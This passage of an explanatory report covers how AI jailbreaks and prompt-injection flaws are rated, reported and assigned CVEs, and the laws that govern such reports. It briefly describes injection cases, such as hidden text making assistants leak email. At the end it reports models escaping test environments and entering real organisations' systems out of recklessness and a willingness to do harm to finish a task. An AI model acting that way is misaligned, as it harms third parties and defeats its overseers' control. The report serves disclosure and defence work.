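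*The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post on the blog thezvi, proposed an experiment that would have answered the question. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5, and others would try with the weaker models. Anthropic was right about the risk if Fable 5 did no better than those models, while the government had reason to worry if only Fable 5 found the flaw. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

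### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

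The fix supports part of each side's argument. Anthropic was able to block the technique in less than three weeks. But the fix also hampered defenders, as Moussouris had predicted, because the classifier cannot reliably tell an attacker's request for repairs from a programmer's.

It is also unclear how much the fix protects anyone. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the flaws in Amazon's report, so an attacker might get a similar answer from the weaker model. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution against harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Sending more requests to Opus 4.8 also leaves users more exposed to prompt injection, as Anthropic's September tests showed.

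The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

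Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

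The level depends on scores for four things, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on only one vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
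| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and a jailbreak scores highly if it helps even experienced hackers. Ease of weaponization concerns how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use the technique once they have it.

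To rate a jailbreak, a reviewer first scores capability gain, which goes up to 4. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the reviewer stops. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The final level can be higher but not lower. A reviewer might raise it if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

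Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. The same discovery today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's other examples, which are at the two ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials as CJS-0.

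On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, even though the technique was easy to use, because weaker models could match the finding. The government would presumably have disputed the score for capability gain, so the scale would not have settled the argument in June. But both sides could have used it to see that they disagreed about one score and needed an experiment like the one thezvi proposed.

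### How it compares with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its scale, CJS, on CVSS, the 0-to-10 system used to score the WinRAR flaw at 7.8. Both combine several ratings into one severity that companies and governments can use when they discuss a flaw. CVSS rates the damage to the system under attack, so the WinRAR flaw would still score 7.8 if attackers had ten other ways into the same computer. But CJS counts only what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has.

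That suits jailbreaks, which harm people outside the conversation and often produce information that is available elsewhere. It also means a rating can quickly go out of date, because a jailbreak's score rises when somebody posts the technique online and falls when other models become as capable. A CJS level therefore means little without a date. The CVSS base score for a software flaw doesn't change for either reason.

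Because CJS compares a jailbreak with other tools, if several companies release models that can all be jailbroken to do something dangerous, each new jailbreak adds little and may score low, even though the public is in more danger than before. A low CJS level is a reasonable argument against recalling one model while leaving the others available, but it does not show that the behaviour is safe.

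The scale in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, bases 40% of its score on how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, which CJS does not count separately. CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. Three roughly match Anthropic's, but the fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when an agent carries out a long task. That would be a useful addition, since an attacker who can keep an agent working for hours may gain much more than one who gets a single answer.

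### Adoption and objections

No other company appears to have formally adopted CJS since July. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft it, but that does not commit them to using it. Anthropic still labels it an early draft.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US government has stopped using its scores to set federal deadlines for fixing flaws. The objection is weaker for cases like Amazon's, in which the attacker gets help with hacking through their own account, regardless of how anyone else has set up the model.

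Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies drafting the scale make the models it would rate. It would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives in it, so the companies could still contribute to the scale without owning it.

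In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support CJS and ask other developers to join, but point out that AI companies grade jailbreaks of their own models and look better if they grade them low. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and companies to publish how often they overrule the expert. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to do the grading. The incentive to grade low is real, and the rule that a CJS level can go up but not down does little about it, because a company can start with a low score for capability gain.

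### A programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Most bug bounties exclude jailbreaks, and the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* accepted only universal jailbreaks about biological threats. A researcher without Amazon's contacts would have struggled to find where to report the same finding.

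The new programme's terms are unusually open, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Telling other companies is important because a jailbreak technique that works on one company's model often works on another's. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

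The programme's main drawback is that it does not pay. It also covers only one kind of harm in one model. Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks pays but still requires a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference comes from outside pressure, not the size of the risk. The timing supports them, since Anthropic announced the open programme on the day the government lifted its controls. There is some case for more secrecy about biological weapons, because potential victims cannot be patched the way software can. But that justifies withholding the prompts and answers, not making researchers keep quiet about a jailbreak's existence after the company has fixed it.

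Other companies offer less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Which steps of ordinary disclosure took place

| Step | What happened with Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| Private report to the vendor | Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Fortune |
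| Triage | Anthropic judged the finding minor and the government judged it serious |
| Time for a fix | The government ordered restrictions three days after the launch |
| Fix | Anthropic had a new classifier ready by 30 June |
| Public identifier | None reported |
| Advisory | Anthropic described the finding, the fix and its side effects on 30 June |
| Publication by the finder | Amazon would not discuss its contacts with the government, and Moussouris described the technique publicly |

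Amazon seems to have begun in the normal way. Telling the government was also within the usual rules, since researchers often involve a third party when a flaw might affect national security. The process went wrong at triage, when the vendor and the government disagreed about severity and lacked an outside party that both trusted. A coordinator such as CERT/CC might have helped, since CERT/CC had already published a notice about two jailbreaks affecting ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots.

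The government then allowed no time for a fix. Google Project Zero allows seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw, although after its deadline it publishes the flaw rather than forcing a shutdown. If officials had firm evidence that a hostile state was using Mythos, they had a reason to act faster, but they did not give Anthropic that reason.

During the shutdown, outside researchers could not take the normal step of checking the claim themselves, because they could not use the model. After it returned, the new classifier blocked the technique, so they still could not easily reproduce the original behaviour. The shutdown did make Moussouris's early description of the technique less risky than usual, since the public could not try it on Fable 5.

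CNAS proposes a standing process, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. Government staff would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity before officials decided what to do. Under this process, staff would have tested Anthropic's main claim before the shutdown instead of after it. Officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with the models they were leaving online, though the process would not make the government a neutral judge.

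Without a process like this, companies may become more reluctant to share what they know. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned Nolan's readers that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company has a reason to keep a report of a minor jailbreak to itself if it expects the report to get its product taken offline.

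## Shared reporting forms, public identifiers and legal duties, 2024 to 2026

Amazon's finding concerned one company's model, and Amazon knew whom to tell. Reporting a flaw that affects several companies' models is harder. In conventional software, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can notify every affected vendor, and a CVE number lets them all refer to the same flaw. Since 2024, researchers, the CVE Program and lawmakers have tried to extend these arrangements to AI.

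### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", a version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure that would also cover problems such as bias. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so the developer has to write down that intent and scope before anyone can say the model has a flaw.

Their proposal adds four things to the usual process:

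- The developer publishes an extended model card, a document describing what the model should do, what it should not do and its known limits.
- If many people use the model for something the developer did not foresee, that use comes into scope.
- An automated check helps to reproduce reported problems.
- An independent panel settles disputes between researchers and the developer.

The panel matters because either side can mislead the public. A developer can reject a valid report by saying the mistakes fall within the model's normal error rate, a claim outsiders often cannot check. A researcher can make a good system look bad by collecting its worst mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation models, which apply a complicated rulebook to billions of people. Even a careful outsider would struggle to tell a flaw in those models from an understandable error.

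This process might have shortened the argument over ChatGPT's false memories in 2024. OpenAI would probably have stated in an extended model card that only the user can change what ChatGPT remembers, and Rehberger could have appealed when OpenAI closed his report. But OpenAI would have had to agree in advance to accept the panel's decisions, and companies gain little from letting outsiders overrule them.

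The organisers of a public testing event at the DEF CON security conference tried the idea in August 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and prepared reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel handled disputes. Longpre and colleagues say the event showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. The event is weaker evidence that companies would accept a panel, because a ruling at a conference matters much less to a developer than a ruling on a product with paying customers.

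### Why one report should reach several vendors

In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the paper came out of a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways to share information about flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* quotes Longpre as saying the infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws at AI companies "lags far behind" that of cybersecurity.

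Many AI products run on the same model, so they can all inherit its flaws. Models from different companies can also share flaws, probably because the companies train them in similar ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of odd-looking text that made openly available models answer harmful questions. The same strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

Agents have the same problem. Knight (2026) reports in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that in mid-2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a trick that worked on several AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The trick convinced the model that it was playing a game, and the browser might then try to hack a website. LayerX said the companies had fixed the flaw.

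If a researcher reports a flaw that affects several vendors to only one of them and publishes after that vendor's fix, attackers learn how to target the other vendors' customers. The first vendor could warn the others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the researcher has to contact each company.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to reduce this work. They first compared 12 existing systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

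The 49 experts consulted came from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them. Some of the researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

The next table compares FLARE-AI with three vendors' forms, as the team found them between July 2025 and January 2026.

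| | Anthropic (HackerOne) | Google | OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 5 | 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 |
| All fields | 9 to 20 | 10 to 12 | 7 | 17 to 30 |
| Allows anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Asks about public disclosure | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row affects triage, because a vendor needs to act faster if the researcher has already published the flaw or is about to.

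If a researcher finds that hidden text in a shared document can make Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each leak the user's email through an image, separate forms mean finding the right channel at each company, checking whether it accepts the flaw, and filling in 17 or 18 required fields in total. Reporting it to CERT/CC as well adds another 13. Informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

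With FLARE-AI, the process would go like this:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The form asks only the questions relevant to those answers. The researcher selects the three products and describes the attack once.
3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that software can read, and suggests recipients.
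4. The researcher downloads the report or chooses who should receive it.

The report could go to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure between vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's staff can review the report, contact the three companies and issue CVE numbers if the flaw qualifies. This could help the researcher more than the shorter form does, because an experienced organisation would deal with vendors that stop replying.

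The researcher would still face three sets of rules on which flaws qualify and when to publish, so the slowest company could delay everybody. Sending the report to other organisations might also break a bounty programme's confidentiality rules, so researchers should check those rules before sending it.

FLARE-AI has been online since 1 July 2026, but only as a demonstration. At its release, it could deliver reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and Zhu and colleagues were still working on connections to the rest. For now, the researcher in the example would probably have to send at least some copies by hand. The team has listed the effects on reporting and triage as questions for future research, so the argument for using FLARE-AI is based mainly on its design.

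Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but that such schemes can attract many minor reports. This is a serious concern, given how many worthless reports curl received. A form that sends a weak report to a dozen organisations can also waste staff time at each of them. The standard format should make duplicates easier to spot, and review by CERT/CC could filter out weak reports, though that review would need funding.

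Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which reduces this risk. But each additional recipient could leak a working attack, so a researcher may want to send the full text only to the affected vendors and a coordinator.

Chowdhury's other concern was that reporting schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations. The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 18 June, could provide this by directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a reporting programme for AI flaws. A House committee has approved an amended version, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The programme would be voluntary for developers, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah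 Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. It might make disclosure easier for willing companies, but a company could still fix a flaw without disclosing it.

### When an AI flaw can receive a CVE

A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation that can assign CVE numbers, often for flaws in its own products. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. Under these rules, a CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product it covers and the flaw is public or likely to become public.

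CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must not decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, and the rules name AI and cloud services as examples. They should also assign a number whether or not a fix is available. A vendor therefore cannot properly refuse a CVE just because a flaw involves a language model or because nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely.

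The most important rule for prompt injection concerns defences that are imperfect by nature. Getting past one does not usually count as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific mistake. A filter that looks for malicious prompts is a good example of such a defence. The rules do not discuss the cases in the next table, but they suggest these answers:

| Case | Is it a vulnerability? | Reason |
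|---|---|---|
| A pupil gets homework answers from a school chatbot | No | It has no effect on security |
| New wording gets an injection past a filter | Probably not | The filter was always imperfect |
| ChatGPT's address check trusts Bing links that forward to other sites | Probably | The check contains a specific mistake |
| A coding agent's default settings let a stranger's message steal its keys | Probably | The defaults allow direct exploitation |
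| A user turns on a documented mode that edits files without asking | Probably not | The user knowingly changed the default |

This largely agrees with Thacker's view that the vulnerability is usually what the product lets the model do. The CVE Program's AI working group, which drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, similarly emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

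But a CVE record can name prompt injection as the weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, has an entry for it, CWE-1427. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. A later CVE record for GitLab, a software development platform, uses the entry. The record lists the affected versions and credits a researcher who reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty, according to CIRCL.

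When a flaw affects several products, those that share the vulnerable code share one CVE, while those with separate code should usually get one each. The document attack on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT would probably need three CVEs, since each company presumably wrote its own code for loading images.

### When a vendor refuses

A vendor that is a CNA normally has the first chance to assign a number. Once a flaw is public, however, the vendor cannot prevent a number from being assigned by refusing or staying silent. If it has not agreed within 72 hours, a higher authority in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that authority must get another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours.

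The CVE Program did not list this option among its changes in August, so it probably already existed when Guan published his attack on three coding agents in April. He might have been able to get CVE numbers even though Anthropic, Google and GitHub had not assigned any. The vendors could have argued that the flaws depended on how customers set up the agents, but someone else would have decided whether to assign the numbers.

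One of August's changes requires a CNA to offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that would restrict the CVE's assignment or publication. A CNA that doesn't do this loses the right to decide first. A vendor that takes CVE requests only through a bounty programme with a strict non-disclosure agreement could therefore lose control of the CVE number, which gives it a reason to offer researchers another route.

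Jailbreaks remain mostly outside the public identifier system. They break a vendor's safety policy more often than its security policy, and many get past a safeguard that was already imperfect. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks, but two companies cannot use a rating to check that they are discussing the same one.

### Flaws that the vendor fixes on its own servers

When a vendor fixes a chatbot on its own servers, users have nothing to install, so some vendors saw no reason to issue a CVE. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that CVEs for hosted services were rare.

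The current rules allow CVE numbers for flaws that affect only hosted services, but require a special tag for them. They recommend that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) disclose a flaw and assign it a number if it could do significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess their own risk.

The flaws in OpenAI's log viewer and in the coding agents that Guan attacked seem to meet the last condition, because customers would need to check for leaked data or cancel keys themselves.

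These are recommendations, though, and the vendor is the first to judge how much harm a flaw could do. If it finds a flaw in a hosted service itself, fixes it and expects nobody else to publish it, the rules give it wide discretion to say nothing. They forbid a CNA to assign a number to a flaw that it does not intend to disclose and does not expect anyone else to disclose.

Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to take any action, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November. Microsoft's policy is why EchoLeak received a CVE after the company had fixed it.

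### Which AI companies issue CVEs

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and GitHub have been CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for years, but they do not always assign CVE identifiers to AI flaws, as Guan's case shows. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

A company's products can receive CVEs even if the company is not a CNA, because another CNA can assign them. The vulnerability tracker AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 CVEs for Anthropic by 12 May 2026, more than two months before the company became a CNA. The earliest is from August 2025. OpenAI's practice is harder to establish. No CVE is confirmed for the ChatGPT flaws that Tenable reported or the log-viewer flaw that PromptArmor reported.

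CVEs for AI products are hard to count accurately because a CVE record does not always show whether a flaw involves AI. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues identified only two CVEs for machine-learning systems. One covered a Proofpoint email filter whose scores could help an attacker copy its model. The other covered a flaw that let an attacker run code through a language model. Researchers had also found a way past Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no CVE, even though CERT/CC published a notice about it.

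Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives a total of 48,171 CVEs for all products in 2025, so even Anthropic's 27 is tiny by comparison. That count also doesn't show that Anthropic's products are less secure than those of a company with fewer CVEs. Anthropic may disclose more, and many of its CVEs may concern ordinary mistakes in Claude Code.

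The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot for leading AI companies, mainly to handle the many flaws their models find in other software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a company to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. Those requirements would also be useful for reports about AI products, where an invented result can look convincing.

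### Safe harbour for AI research

A researcher who reports a flaw through the right form can still get into trouble for how they found it. Most of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied offered no safe harbour, and even when a vendor offers one, it may not cover everything an AI researcher does. A policy written for conventional bugs might protect someone who tests a login page but not make clear whether they can ask a model for dangerous instructions.

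Some companies have tried to close this gap, as OpenAI did in 2024. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research, which its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, and waives terms of service that would prohibit the testing. The promise covers only systems the company controls, so if a chatbot runs on another developer's model, the researcher may need that developer's permission too.

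Waiving the terms of service should also help researchers keep their accounts, because companies usually close accounts for breaching those terms. Someone who loses access may be unable to finish the research or check whether a fix works.

US law leaves several risks that a vendor's promise reduces but does not remove:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it defines such research as work on security flaws. Someone testing a chatbot for bias or harmful advice cannot be sure that it applies.
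- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts attempts to get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Exemptions provide limited protection for security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new one for research into the trustworthiness of AI, because it thought that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' terms and account closures.
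- Some material is illegal to possess whatever the person's intentions. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material during a test, even keeping or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

A vendor can authorise access to its own systems, which greatly reduces the legal risk under anti-hacking laws, but it cannot give anyone permission to possess illegal material. Clear instructions are therefore especially important for reports involving such material. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database's form gave any guidance on it. FLARE-AI does not accept these reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

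The Copyright Office's reasoning was fair within its limits, since most researchers test a chatbot through an ordinary account and do not need to break any technical protection. But it left them dependent on voluntary promises from the companies whose products they criticise.

### What the law requires companies to report

The main new laws on AI and software security in the EU, California and New York mostly apply after an attack or serious harm. If a researcher uses their own account to show that hidden text in a document can make an assistant leak email, and nobody has used the attack against a real victim, none of these laws requires the vendor to tell a regulator about the report.

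| Law | Reporting duty starts | What a company must report | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A serious incident | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
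| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

**The EU AI Act** defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A researcher who tests a flaw on their own account causes none of these. If attackers used the same flaw to steal many people's email, the company might have to report a breach of fundamental rights, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

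Developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Article 73 of the act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. A report that hidden text in a CV can fool the software would not trigger that duty by itself.

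**SB 53** applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
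- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that leaked one person's mailbox would fall far short of that. The law would require a report only if a hijacked agent contributed to something on the scale of a major attack on infrastructure.

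**The RAISE Act**, as amended, closely follows California's approach and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them less time to report than California's law does, but neither law would cover an ordinary prompt injection.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to ordinary vulnerability disclosure. It covers products with digital elements, including software, sold in the EU. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a prompt injection flaw, but the duty to report begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's own test does not trigger it. Once it has that evidence, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell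 affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

Claude Code fits the act's definition fairly easily because people install it, but it is less clear how the act applies to chatbots. The act also covers a manufacturer's remote servers if an installed product needs them to work, which probably includes the servers behind a chatbot's phone app. A chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside the act, even if it runs on the same servers as the app and has the same flaw.

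From 11 December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. After releasing a security update, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do. They may delay publication briefly to give users time to install the update. Manufacturers of products covered by the act would then have to publish something close to an advisory for any prompt injection flaw they fixed, even if no attacker had ever used it.

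## AI labs disclose their own incidents and other people's flaws, 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also send vulnerability reports, because their models have become good at finding flaws in other people's software. This puts the companies in the position of outside researchers in disputes over deadlines, credit and secrecy. In July 2026 both also had to report their own incidents, after their models entered other organisations' computers during security tests.

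### Rules for reporting flaws to others

In June 2025, OpenAI announced its rules for reporting flaws in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explained that the company expected coordinated disclosure to become a necessary practice as AI systems became more capable. A security engineer checks each finding before OpenAI reports it privately. Under the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent and does not commit to a strict timeline. But it allows itself broad exceptions, for example when a vendor does not respond or has not acted diligently. It generally does not take part in bug bounties, so it also avoids their confidentiality terms.

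Anthropic currently gives vendors a 90-day deadline, as Google Project Zero does, but will shorten it sharply for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | No fixed limit | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
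| Extension | – | 14 days if the vendor is making progress |
| Attackers already exploit the flaw | May publish without consent | 7 days, plus 7 more if the vendor is working on a fix |
| The vendor does not reply | May publish or tell a coordinator | Tells a coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline |
| The two disagree about severity | May publish | Usually accepts the vendor's view |
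| Credit | "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", or sometimes a person or AI agent | Not mentioned |
| What it asks of people who report to it | Secrecy until OpenAI authorises publication | Secrecy until Anthropic confirms in writing |

Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details.

The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers' models will soon find the same flaws, but many vendors may struggle to meet them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The rate for Project Zero's reports is far higher. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some of Anthropic's reports were probably recent and volunteers maintain much open-source software. Still, if projects keep patching this slowly, a 30-day limit will make many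 unfixed flaws public. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by suggesting a patch where it can.

A deadline also has little effect unless the finder keeps to it. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not published ten findings that were past the 90-day limit. By November the dashboard included details of flaws whose disclosure window had closed.

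Both companies give themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's products than they give to people who report flaws to them. From January, a volunteer who maintains a free program will have 30 days to fix a critical flaw that Claude finds, but Anthropic sets no date after which someone who finds a critical flaw in Claude Code can publish it without the company's agreement.

Tenable recorded no replies to its requests for updates on two ChatGPT flaws. If a vendor had treated OpenAI that way, OpenAI's own disclosure policy would have let it publish, and the same exception would have helped Tenable. The companies could remove much of this imbalance by letting researchers apply the same deadlines and exceptions to them.

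They also differ from ordinary practice in assigning CVE numbers. In its rules for incoming reports, OpenAI says it will generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. Most ChatGPT flaws would therefore get no number from OpenAI, whereas Microsoft gave one to EchoLeak, a flaw it fixed on its own servers.

### Claude in other organisations' systems

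On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

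In each test, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

Anthropic published a week after it started looking, which is very quick for vulnerability disclosure. California's incident-reporting law probably did not require it to publish, since nobody was hurt. But the incidents went back months, and nobody could warn the affected organisations until Anthropic looked. The two it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

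Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated:

| Date | What Anthropic published | What it judged had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Three incidents, with dates and the models involved | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment |
| 31 August | New rules for its own tests and for outside testers | A security failure, plus "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a task |
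| September | A fourth incident and a detailed analysis | "Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models, on top of the open connection |

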